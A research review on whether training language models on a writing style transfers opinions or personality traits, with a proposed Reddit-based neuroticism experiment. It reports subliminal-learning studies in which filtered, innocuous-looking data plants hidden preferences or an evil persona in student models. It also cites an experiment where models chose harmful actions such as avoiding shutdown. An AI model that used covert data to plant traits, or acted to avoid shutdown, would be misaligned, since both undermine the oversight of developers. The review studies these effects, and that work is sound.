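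In *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), draganover, Bhongade and colleagues did this with ordinary-looking text. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B answer everyday questions while filling its answers with love for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They used about a hundred search patterns per subject to remove answers that mentioned it. GPT-5 mini then rated each remaining answer three times for positive feeling towards the subject, and they discarded any answer that scored above zero even once.

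Student models from two other families, Qwen3 14B and OLMo 2 13B, still started naming the subject as their favorite leader, place or religion. They seemed about as susceptible as Gemma 3 12B itself. Training on control data did not have this effect.

However, the filtered text still had relevant content. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* notes that the New York answers recommended public transit as a solution to climate change, and that the Stalin answers were full of "forging ahead". Some students also learned to prefer something close to the target, such as Lenin instead of Stalin, or Eastern Orthodoxy instead of Catholicism, which suggests that they were learning from the text's meaning rather than from an arbitrary code. In an informal test described in the comments, Claude Opus 4.5 identified three of the five subjects from the data when told what kind of thing to look for.

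Another commenter gives the example of tweed, which is more popular in Britain than elsewhere. Answers that favor tweed could make any model favor Britain more. The experiment is good evidence that such associations can change a student that shares no weights with the teacher. But the associations were mostly about content, so the experiment doesn't show that style can do the same.

### Numbers that work on other models

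Later experiments found that even plain numbers can sometimes affect a different model from the one that wrote them, though much more weakly. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million lists of numbers from a Qwen2.5 teacher that favored cats. A Qwen2.5 student trained on the lists then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A student based on Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

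Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the most systematic study, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models that exist in versions with different starting weights or training data. They trained thousands of students with many settings and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. Chance alone would rarely put more than 5% of students in this group.

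| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

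Shared starting weights therefore help a great deal but aren't necessary. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the students had trained for so long that they had become worse at predicting ordinary text. Some traits may not pass between different models at all. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters passed this skill through ordinary answers to a student built on the same model, raising its accuracy from about 27% to 60%. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control.

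It isn't clear what the different models share. One possibility is how often particular numbers appear. Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's, which removed any pattern in their order. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. In OLMo, 5% to 36% remained. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

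Frequencies alone can carry a preference, which is relevant here because function-word rates are also frequencies. But Tang and colleagues tested this only when the teacher and student were the same model, so their result doesn't show that frequencies can carry a preference to a different model.

Transfer also depends on what models learn in pretraining. When Tang and colleagues used copies of Pythia saved at different points in pretraining, preferences passed through numbers only weakly between early copies, but much more strongly between late ones. All the copies began with the same weights, so starting weights can't explain the difference.

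### What the student copies

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student mainly copies a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to a model's activations to change its behavior. To find the teacher's vector for cats, they averaged the model's activations on requests for numbers, once with the prompt "You love cats" and once with a neutral prompt, and took the difference.

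Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing this shift removed more than half of the effect on the student's preferences. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented almost anything from passing to the student.

In this account, the cat vector makes a model favor cats, but it also has side effects, such as slightly changing the numbers the model writes. A student with the same weights can reproduce those numbers by learning the same vector, which also makes it favor cats. In another model, the cat vector has different side effects. Steering a version of OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers of Qwen teachers. The account also explains why some preferences don't pass to the student. Neither adding the corresponding vector directly nor training on a teacher's numbers made the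 model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

Others dispute parts of this account. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students copy a steering vector when researchers steered the teacher with one, but not when they gave the teacher a prompt, the case Blank and colleagues mainly studied. Results also conflict on how the training method affects transfer. Blank and colleagues and Nief and colleagues both found that transfer disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model.

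This account is useful for human text mainly because it allows one direction to affect several kinds of behavior. Pretraining could give a model a direction for anxious writing that makes both worried statements and the word "I" more likely. Fine-tuning on text with many uses of "I" might then shift the model along that direction, even if the text expressed no worry. Many models could have this link because it comes from human writing. None of these experiments tested this, since their traits came from prompts or deliberate training rather than human authors.

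### Which results could extend to human text

The most relevant evidence comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, because their method doesn't need a teacher to write the data. They started with an ordinary dataset of paired answers, where one answer in each pair is marked as better. For a given behavior, such as always responding in Spanish, they wrote a prompt s that asks for it. They then scored each answer r to a question p by how much the prompt raises its probability:

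score = log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p).

They kept the pairs with the largest score gap between the better and worse answers, and fine-tuned a student to prefer the better answers. The student learned to respond in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. The method also taught students to prefer an animal and to adopt the persona of an evil ruler, and it worked when the student and the scoring model came from different model families.

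*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), lecture notes on this research, attributes the effect to many weak correlations adding up. Suppose each example pushes the student towards a trait by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 examples, the total push and its standard deviation are both 100. After a million, the push is 10,000 but the standard deviation is only 1,000, because it grows with the square root of the number of examples. A weak link between style and disposition might therefore matter over a whole corpus.

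But Aden-Ali and colleagues used a model to pick the examples that would push hardest towards the chosen behavior. Nobody selects an anxious person's sentences this way. Their style would push a model towards anxiety only to the extent that the model associates that style with anxiety, and the writer's other habits might push it towards other traits.

Gisler and colleagues came closest to separating wording from meaning. They had GPT-4.1 nano teachers paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and kept only the paraphrases that another model judged faithful. Students of a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. For eagles, the difference was 11 points, and for three other animals it was under 4. The preference for dolphins passed to students almost as strongly when the sentences insulted dolphins.

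This shows that wording can transmit a preference even when the meaning stays nearly fixed. However, the teacher and student were the same model, so shared weights could explain the whole effect. Repeating the experiment with a student from another model family would show whether any of the effect depends on associations common across models.

If human writing style changes models through learned associations, a model would pick up the disposition it connects with a style, which may not be the author's. For example, saying "I" often is only weakly linked to neuroticism, so fine-tuning on a calm writer who constantly says "I" could make a model more anxious. Fine-tuning on thousands of anxious writers should also make a model more anxious on average, but the effect would probably be weak.

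## Checking whether training on a writing style changes a model's opinions

If a model has learned to associate a style with certain opinions, fine-tuning it on that style might shift its own opinions. To test this, researchers change the style of some texts, keep the content the same, and see whether training on them changes a model's answers about unrelated matters. The procedure has four steps:

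1. Collect texts on a subject that has nothing to do with the opinions of interest.
2. Rewrite them in another style, and discard any whose meaning has changed.
3. Fine-tune one copy of a model on the rewritten texts and another copy on the originals.
4. Ask both copies the same questions, for example about politics, and compare their answers.

The copy trained on the originals matters because fine-tuning on almost anything can change a model's answers. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, gave two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fewer than a hundred short training examples each. One copy learned to name sports teams from coastal US states as its favorites, and the other learned to name teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative. Instead, both copies' political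 answers changed in mostly the same way. For example, both supported gun rights more than the original model did. Someone who had trained only the Southern copy could have concluded that favoring Southern teams had made it more conservative. Terry suggests that the training may have taught both copies to express opinions, which the original model usually says it doesn't have.

### Evolution in the style of Donald Trump

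One informal experiment followed this procedure with an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace. A researcher had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 848 excerpts to sound like Donald Trump's tweets. The researcher fine-tuned separate copies of a larger OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, on the rewritten excerpts, the originals, and an equal mix of both. Each copy took a political test ten times.

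The copy trained on the rewritten excerpts became significantly more authoritarian. The mixture had a similar but smaller effect. The models' explanations for their answers also reflected the shift.

Wallace's essay isn't about politics, but rewriting it could have added political content. To check, the researcher had GPT-4o mini label each rewritten excerpt on a five-point scale from very left-wing to very right-wing. It rated almost all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. But the trained model had become more authoritarian, which this scale doesn't measure. A text can praise strength or mock opponents without being left-wing or right-wing. GPT-4o mini was also labeling its own rewrites.

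The political test, the Political Compass, also has problems. It asks how strongly people agree with 62 statements and converts the answers into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian). In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, four with political content and four without. The nonpolitical datasets significantly changed the social score in 15 of 16 cases, and the political ones in 13 of 16. Rewording the instructions often changed the scores too. A shift on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model's politics have changed, unless it is clearly larger than the shift from training on the original texts.

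A model could also score as more authoritarian just because its answers had become less consistent. Chatbots tend to start on the libertarian left of this test, so more random answers would move their scores towards the middle, and therefore towards authoritarianism. Terry's sports models gave more scattered answers than the original model. Repeating the test ten times shows how much one model's answers vary, but not whether a second round of fine-tuning would produce the same shift.

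### What else could explain the shift

Even if the shift is real, GPT-4.1 may have recognized a famous person instead of learning anything from the style itself. Trump's tweets are easy to identify, and the model was trained on a great deal of text about his politics, so it could have begun answering as he would. This would be a kind of adoption, but it wouldn't apply to a writer the model doesn't know. The rewritten excerpts are probably also a caricature, with Trump's best-known habits in nearly every line. A better test would use the style of an obscure writer with known political views.

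Betley and colleagues report a related experiment as one of several examples of what they call "weird generalization". As Terry describes it, they trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to act as if it were from the nineteenth century in other ways too. In both experiments, narrow training data suggest a certain kind of speaker, and the model seems to fill in the speaker's other traits. But old bird names are content, so that experiment doesn't show that style alone can have this effect. Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* doesn't show this either, because its training data expressed unpopular tastes in music, architecture and so on, which are also content. After training on these data, GPT-4.1 gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to an average of 15.9% of unrelated test questions.

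The rewriting may also have added content to the Trump-style excerpts. In an invented example, "Many island birds have lost the power of flight" might become "Island birds can't fly anymore. They HAD wings. Total losers!" The capital letters and short sentences are style, but "losers" expresses an attitude of contempt for the weak. A model could become more authoritarian by learning from hundreds of such remarks, even if none of them mentions politics.

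Finally, the rewriter may have left traces of its persona in the text. GPT-4o mini wrote in the role of Trump, much as the teacher models in subliminal learning experiments wrote in the role of owl lovers. The two OpenAI models may not share weights, but *Subliminal Learning Across Models* found that a positive attitude toward a subject can pass between model families through ordinary-looking text. Using a rewriter from another company would only make this explanation less likely. Having people rewrite the excerpts would rule it out, though they might add their own attitudes.

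### Does style select a persona?

A common explanation for these results is that fine-tuning on a style selects a persona. In pretraining, a model learns to predict many kinds of writers. Fine-tuning on one style makes the model more likely to imitate the writers who use it, including their opinions. The researcher who ran the Trump experiment suggests that this may help explain why chatbots often express left-wing views, since the human raters who help train them may reward a style that the models associate with the left. But companies also train chatbots directly on how to answer political questions, which could produce the same views regardless of style.

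If the persona explanation is right, the effect should be larger when a style is more closely linked to a disposition. Trump's style identifies one person, while frequent use of "I" is only weakly linked to neuroticism. About 53% of people who use "I" more than average would have above-average neuroticism, instead of 50%, so if fine-tuning made a model behave like a typical mixture of them, it should become only slightly more neurotic.

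However, a model might exaggerate such a link. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with dry, academic, right-leaning answers. The model then moved to the right on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice. Showing the original model five of the answers in its prompt usually had a much smaller effect on those subjects. This result is about content rather than style, but it suggests that fine-tuning can push a model further than a few examples would.

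Training on the same economic arguments shifted the model's opinions on other subjects less when Graham and colleagues rewrote the arguments in a chatbot's friendly tone. This may be because the original academic tone suggests a particular kind of person, while the chatbot tone is close to how the model already writes.

Another of their findings is harder to explain with a persona. In questions about physical directions, models trained on right-leaning economics more often chose "right" over "left", "clockwise" over "counterclockwise" and "starboard" over "port". Across all such questions, they picked the right-hand option 54% to 55% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and 39% to 42% for models trained on left-leaning economics. A conservative economist has no reason to prefer these directions, so some of what spreads through fine-tuning may be associations between words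 rather than the traits of an imagined person.

### Food safety and swearing

Two experiments changed the tone of factual texts without imitating anyone in particular. In the first, Graham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 give accurate answers to 100 questions about food safety, and then give the same answers in the voice of a wellness magazine. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on each version and had a language model rate how credulous each copy's answers to other questions were, from 0 to 1.

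Training on the wellness version raised the credulity score by 0.48 on health and 0.24 on science. Training on the plain version slightly lowered both. The wellness copy also pushed back less against dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58 on these prompts, down from 0.74. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the user, while the wellness copy offered sympathy.

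The credulity scores probably measure tone as well as belief. The wellness copy's score also rose by 0.27 on control questions meant to be unrelated, slightly more than on science. The judge may rate an answer as credulous because its tone is mystical, whatever the answer claims. The training texts also differed in more than style. They described food as "pure" or "compromised", which suggests a way of thinking about food even if every fact is correct. The drop in pushback is better evidence, because withholding a correction changes what the model does for the user.

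The second experiment comes from *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. A researcher had one language model describe topics from Wikipedia and another add profanity to the descriptions without changing the facts. Two models screened the results for hostility and other changes, which left about 2,000 texts. The researcher trained one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the profane texts and another on the originals.

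The profane copy became ruder and sometimes selfish or malicious, while the other copy gave no malicious answers. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the profane copy often proposed far-left policies, such as a global minimum wage and extreme redistribution of wealth. The researcher concluded that its answers were consistent with "the type of person who swears a lot". That conclusion fits the persona explanation, but it is one person's reading of the answers that an automated grader rated worst.

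If the model did adopt such a persona, the persona may have come from a stereotype. People who swear more describe themselves as only slightly more disagreeable, but observers judge them to be much more disagreeable. A model learns from text written by both observers and people who swear.

The grader was also biased against the style it was supposed to ignore. It gave a harmless, enthusiastic description of the Svalbard seed vault 10 points out of 100, which the researcher attributed to the answer being full of swear words. Telling another grader that profanity was acceptable reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Studies that use a language model to judge opinions should therefore test the judge on pairs of answers with the same content but different styles.

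The rudeness may also have a simpler explanation, which is that training changed only how often the model swears. Once an answer contains a swear word, the model is more likely to continue aggressively, because texts with swearing often do. The researcher proposes testing this by giving the untrained model the beginning of an answer, up to the first swear word, and seeing whether it continues in the same way. Questions that a model answers with a single letter also avoid this problem, because they leave no room for style.

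### Models that imitate other models

Another way to test the persona explanation is to ask a fine-tuned model about its identity. Chatbots have recognizable styles, and recent pretraining corpora contain a lot of text by and about them. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers collected several chatbots' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, removed any that mentioned AI models or the companies behind them, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. After training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, OLMo-3 32B, a research model, called itself Claude in 52.8% of its answers to questions about its identity, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers to the same everyday questions.

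Style seems to be the main cause. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite Claude's answers in "caveman" English, such as "Brazil have many cities", and remove their formatting. This eliminated nearly all the effect in two of the three models they tested. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect fell from 66 to 28 percentage points, so the content of Claude's answers may also have influenced that model. However, rewriting in caveman English can remove details as well as style, so the test doesn't fully separate style from content.

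A model can claim to be Claude without adopting Claude's opinions. After training on Claude's answers, a large Qwen model claimed to be Claude 40% of the time, but it still often gave the Chinese government's position on sensitive Chinese topics. For example, it called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers to one question, whereas Claude called Taiwan's status "complex and contested". Alibaba had probably trained the Qwen model on such topics, and 1,000 everyday answers from Claude may have been too few to undo that.

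A 2026 follow-up separated the chatbot that wrote the answers (the producer) from the chatbot whose style they imitated (the target). GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 1,000 questions while imitating each of the other two. The prompt either named the target or gave three unlabeled examples of the target's answers. The researchers fine-tuned three student models on each of the 12 resulting sets of answers, for 36 fine-tunes in total.

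To measure style, they trained a classifier that told the three chatbots' ordinary answers apart with 82% accuracy. According to the classifier, imitation moved the answers an average of 13.7 percentage points towards the target's style, and the students' own writing then moved 10.6 points towards it. But the students' claims to be the target rose by only 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 2.2), and their claims to be the producer stayed 17.7 points higher than after training on human answers.

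If style selected a whole persona, a Gemini model that learned to write more like Claude should also say more often that it is Claude. Student models generally didn't do this, and those that picked up more of the target's style were no more likely to claim the target's identity. The simplest version of the persona explanation therefore looks wrong. Formatting and sentence length may affect how a model writes, while other features of the text affect who it claims to be.

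The imitations were far from perfect, though. In 35 of the 36 cases, the classifier still rated the student's writing as most similar to the producer's. The students may have been responding to stylistic habits that the producers failed to hide, so a perfect imitation might have changed the students' claimed identity. DeepSeek-V3.1 was a partial exception. When Gemini imitated Claude, DeepSeek's claims shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28 points if the prompt named Claude and by 16 points if it gave examples, even though the examples changed DeepSeek's writing more.

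The 17.7-point figure also overstates how much identity passed from the producers to the students. Training on human answers made two of the students much less likely to name their own model family, and training on AI answers lowered this tendency less. One of the two was GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that already tends to call itself GPT. Some of its claims to be GPT after training on GPT-4o's answers may therefore come from that existing tendency.

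This study is a reason to be cautious about the Trump experiment but doesn't refute it. GPT-4o mini imitated Trump much as Gemini imitated Claude, so the student may have responded to something other than the imitated style. But what a model calls itself is different from what political opinions it holds, and one could change without the other, as the Qwen model's answers about Taiwan show.

### Traits of ordinary people

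Companies pay many annotators to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind the annotators prefer. If annotators' taste in style is linked to their opinions, the model might absorb those opinions too. The link between politics and noun use gives some reason to suspect this, but that link is weak.

Two Stanford researchers tested the idea in a small, informally published study. They used conversations on neutral subjects in which people from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico had rated the answers. For each country, they trained a copy of a very small Qwen model on about 600 pairs of answers, rewarding it for preferring the answer that the rater had scored higher. They then compared the copies' opinions with national surveys on topics such as religion and the environment.

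The American and British copies differed slightly in style. The American copy used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks. These were the only reliable differences among 22 features, and one such difference would be expected by chance. A classifier that used all 22 features to tell the two copies apart was right 52.7% of the time. Always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7% of the time, because 150 of the 290 texts came from the American copy.

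There was no clear transfer of opinions. The American and British copies matched their own country's opinions slightly better than those of other countries, and the Chilean and Mexican copies matched theirs slightly worse. None of the four differences was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against transfer, because the model was so small and the training so brief that the study could easily have missed a real effect. The annotators also gave preferences between answers they hadn't written, so the study doesn't test whether people's own writing transmits their opinions.

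In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked for the influence of Nigerian annotators on two generations of Meta's Llama models. Scale AI, a company that recruits annotators, closed its platform to workers in Nigeria in March 2024, between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. If Nigerian annotators influenced the models' style, the chat version of Llama 2 should resemble Nigerian English more than that of Llama 3.1 does.

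Chooi compared how often pairs of neighboring words occurred in the models' answers and in collections of Nigerian and US English. The distances in this table run from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no pairs in common).

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, pretrained only | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat version | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
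| Llama 3.1, pretrained only | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, chat version | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Training Llama 2 to chat moved it away from both kinds of English, but slightly less from Nigerian English, a relative shift of 0.0033 towards Nigerian English. Llama 3.1 moved the other way by 0.0016. Chooi also found that the chat version of Llama 2 favored full forms such as "it is", which are typical of formal Nigerian English, while Llama 3.1 favored contractions such as "it's".

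These shifts are tiny and could have other explanations. Even the pretrained models were closer to the Nigerian collection than to the US one, although most of their training text probably wasn't Nigerian. The measure must therefore reflect something besides national style, such as the kinds of text in each collection. Chooi acknowledges this problem and notes that Meta also changed other parts of the training between the two generations. Nigerian annotators may not have worked on Llama 2 at all, and Chooi only infers that they did from Meta's likely use of Scale AI.

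Some people have blamed Nigerian annotators for chatbots' frequent use of "delve", and the word was about four times as common in the Nigerian collection as in the US one. But the chat version of Llama 3.1 used it 12 times and that of Llama 2 only 7 times, in similar amounts of text, so this evidence is inconclusive. Chooi didn't test the models' opinions, so even a clear result would have been only about style.

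Training on a person's own writing has a much stronger effect on style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned a version of ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Readers compared the model's excerpts with imitations by trained writers, without knowing which were which. For 29 of the 30 authors, they chose the model's excerpt as closer to the author's style more than half the time. The study measured style and quality, but not whether the models had also taken on the authors' opinions. Asking these models about politics wouldn't isolate the effect of style, because an author's complete works also contain the author's opinions.

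## Designing a test of what pretraining absorbs from authors

No published study appears to have trained a language model on the writing of people with measured personalities, kept the subject matter the same, and checked whether the model took on their dispositions. The closest experiments either varied the subject matter or lacked real measurements of the authors' personalities.

### The nearest experiments

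*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that pretraining text can change a model's dispositions. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable values) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only what the text said about AI. They then had each model, acting as an AI assistant, choose between an acceptable action and a tempting harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown.

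A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. When invented documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the training text, the rate fell to 9%. On questions that none of the documents covered, it fell from 40% to 6%. After all the models had gone through the same chatbot training, and with an instruction to behave well, the rates on the covered questions were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

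These documents described the kind of behavior the questions tested, so the experiment concerns content rather than style. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an AI chip, so Tice and colleagues could train only one model per condition and couldn't measure how much models trained the same way differ by chance.

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, looked at style more directly. They continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama-3-8B on eleven mixtures of text, such as court opinions or programming forums, and gave each model a Big Five questionnaire of about 1,000 questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, average neuroticism ranged from 2.75 after training on old books to 3.15 after training on medical papers and Wikipedia. They attribute such differences to features like the frequency of commands and pronouns.

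But court opinions and programming forums differ in far more than grammar. The same problem affects *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (2022), which compares personality estimates for datasets such as Wikipedia with estimates for the models trained on them. The answers in the Llama experiment also look almost random. Answers picked uniformly at random from 1 to 5 would average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The original Llama-3-8B averaged between 3.07 and 3.33 on the five traits, with standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44. If each trait has about 200 questions, random answers would make its average vary by about 0.1 from one test to the next. The eleven neuroticism averages have a standard deviation of 0.12, so chance could explain much of the variation.

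In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from 846,304 social media posts with Big Five scores. They trained models to write like high or low scorers, used them to produce 100,000 short dialogues, and fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 on these dialogues. The larger fine-tuned model averaged 5.0 out of 5 on a questionnaire when its instructions asked for a high level of a trait, and 1.3 when they asked for a low level. Instructions alone, without fine-tuning, produced averages of 5.0 and 1.6. Because the instructions named the trait, the fine-tuned model's scores show that it can play a persona, but not that it adopted one.

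The scores in that dataset don't come from questionnaires either. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), who created the dataset in *PsychAdapter*, used a program to estimate the scores from the text. This probably explains why Li and colleagues could train a classifier to tell high from low scores with 94% accuracy, since the classifier only had to imitate another program.

A direct test could borrow many of its measurements from *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one of six beliefs, such as that one is incapable or that one is capable, and all six sets covered the same events. When asked to choose between statements of the six beliefs, on kinds of question absent from the training,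 the models picked the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 16.7%. When asked factual questions they could answer, models trained on "incapable" reactions also said "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on "capable" ones.

The reactions differed in content, so this isn't evidence about style. Llama-3.1-8B chose the trained belief 22 percentage points more often after learning the reactions as its own replies, but only 16.5 points more often when the same sentences appeared as another person's thoughts, and 11 points more often when they appeared on a therapy worksheet. Most pretraining text is also someone else's words, which suggests that pretraining may have weaker effects than fine-tuning.

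### Choosing the authors

The rest of this design is a proposal that nobody seems to have carried out. Neuroticism is the best trait to start with, because it has the most reliable links to function words.

*PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020) provides a suitable corpus of more than 3 million Reddit comments by 1,608 users who had posted their Big Five test results. These users are more open and less extraverted than most people, but their average neuroticism is at the 50th percentile. The corpus excludes results from services that predict personality from text, because including them would make the link between text and score circular. The scores are still noisy, since the users took at least 12 different tests between them, and for about 600 users a program had to predict which one.

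Researchers would compare the top third of users for neuroticism with the bottom third, with 536 people in each group. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) gives word and comment counts for a closely related Reddit dataset, which average about 25 words per comment. At that average, the 3 million comments would contain about 76 million words, with about 25 million of them in each group.

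The groups must also write about the same things. Reddit is divided into forums by subject, so researchers could pair each comment by a neurotic user with one of similar length and date by a calm user in the same forum. They would exclude forums about personality and mental health, along with every comment that mentions a test result. They would take the same number of words from each person so that a few prolific users couldn't dominate a group. If a classifier given only content words can still tell the groups apart, the matching has failed.

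Gender could also confound the test, since the women in the corpus have an average neuroticism percentile of 51.6 and the men 46.9. But only 599 of the 1,608 users gave their gender, so matching on it would discard most of the data. A compromise is to run the main test on everyone and repeat it on the smaller group matched by gender.

AI-written text would weaken the test, because its style reveals little about the person who posted it. The comments in PANDORA predate ChatGPT, so they need almost no screening. For newer text, current models could do most of the screening. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. Text that a person drafts and a model polishes is harder to detect. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized 81% of the texts in which a person had supplied the ideas but a model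 had written or edited the prose. Detectors would probably do worse on 25-word Reddit comments, since the texts in these tests averaged about 750 words.

### Training the models

The ideal experiment would pretrain models from scratch on the same general text plus a small amount of text by either neurotic or calm authors. If each model needed as much compute as the runs by Tice and colleagues, 34 models would take 680,000 hours on an H100. The 25 million words from each group would also make up less than 0.01% of the training text, whereas Tice and colleagues added 1%.

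If style affects dispositions through associations, a model must first learn from many kinds of writing that a certain style goes with worry. Training a tiny model on one group's comments alone would take little compute, but a model that had read only calm people's comments would have no chance to learn this association, so the experiment couldn't test whether style has this effect.

Continued pretraining is the practical choice. Researchers would take a model that has already learned from general text and train a separate copy on each group's comments, mixed with ordinary text so that the copies don't lose their other abilities. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only in the last 1% of training changed a model more than spreading ten times as many throughout, when measured before chatbot training. A positive result might therefore overstate the effect the same comments would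 have earlier in training, but it would justify the expense of training from scratch.

PolyPythias, a public set of models with 410 million parameters, suits this purpose. It contains ten versions of one model, each with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. Researchers could train a neurotic copy and a calm copy of each version.

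### Four controls

Any two groups of 536 people differ in something, such as how many of them are nurses. To measure how much such chance differences matter, researchers would shuffle the labels by dividing the same users into two groups at random, keeping each person's comments together, and train a model on each group. They would repeat this with new random divisions until they had 19 pairs of models. If the difference between the neurotic and calm models is larger than in all 19 shuffled pairs, and in the predicted direction, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20.

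Repeating the training with new seeds can't replace this control. If every run used the same two groups of authors, an accidental difference between them would appear in every run and look like a reliable effect. Each run should therefore draw a fresh sample from the available authors.

To test whether content explains the difference between the models, researchers would have a language model rewrite both groups' comments in one plain style, then train new models on each group's rewritten comments. If the new models differ as much as the originals did, style probably wasn't the cause.

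Paraphrasing doesn't cleanly separate style from content. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* reports how well classifiers could predict personality from people's texts before and after language models rewrote them. The classifiers scored .658 on the originals and .602 on the rewritten texts, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives .514, so they kept about 61% of their advantage over guessing. The remaining signal could come from content or from stylistic habits that survived the rewriting. Rewriting may also have removed less signal than these scores suggest, because the classifiers learned only from the originals, and classifiers trained on the rewritten texts might have found more.

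Rewriting also adds its own slant. After rewriting, classifiers more often judged writers to be older, more agreeable and less extraverted than they were, and more often mistook Republicans for Democrats. The same model should rewrite both groups' comments so that any slant affects both.

Masking the content tests the opposite possibility, that style works without any help from content. Researchers could replace each content word with a random one of the same grammatical type. They should not use symbols, because the model would learn to write them. "The door was open, and nobody had fed the cat" might become "The river was late, and nobody had sold the lamp". The function words, punctuation and sentence length stay the same. The nonsense might disturb the model in other ways, but the text is equally nonsensical for both groups.

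Changing only the punctuation in calm users' comments would test whether punctuation has an effect by itself. A program would measure how often neurotic users put each mark in each kind of position, such as a comma before "but". It would then edit the calm users' comments to match those rates, without changing any words. If a model trained on the edited comments behaves more like one trained on neurotic users' comments, punctuation alone has an effect. To check that the editing itself isn't responsible, the program should also remove the calm users' punctuation and replace it at their own rates.

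This control is worthwhile only if the two groups punctuate differently, and there is little evidence on whether neuroticism affects punctuation. Researchers can check by counting the punctuation marks in each group's writing before they train any models.

### Measuring the models' dispositions

The simplest measure is a personality questionnaire, but researchers disagree about whether they are valid for language models. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) present what they consider a valid and reliable method for giving models personality tests. Later studies mostly found that a model's answers poorly predict its behavior.

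*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire answers of 12 chat models with their behavior in psychology tasks. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but hardly affected how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

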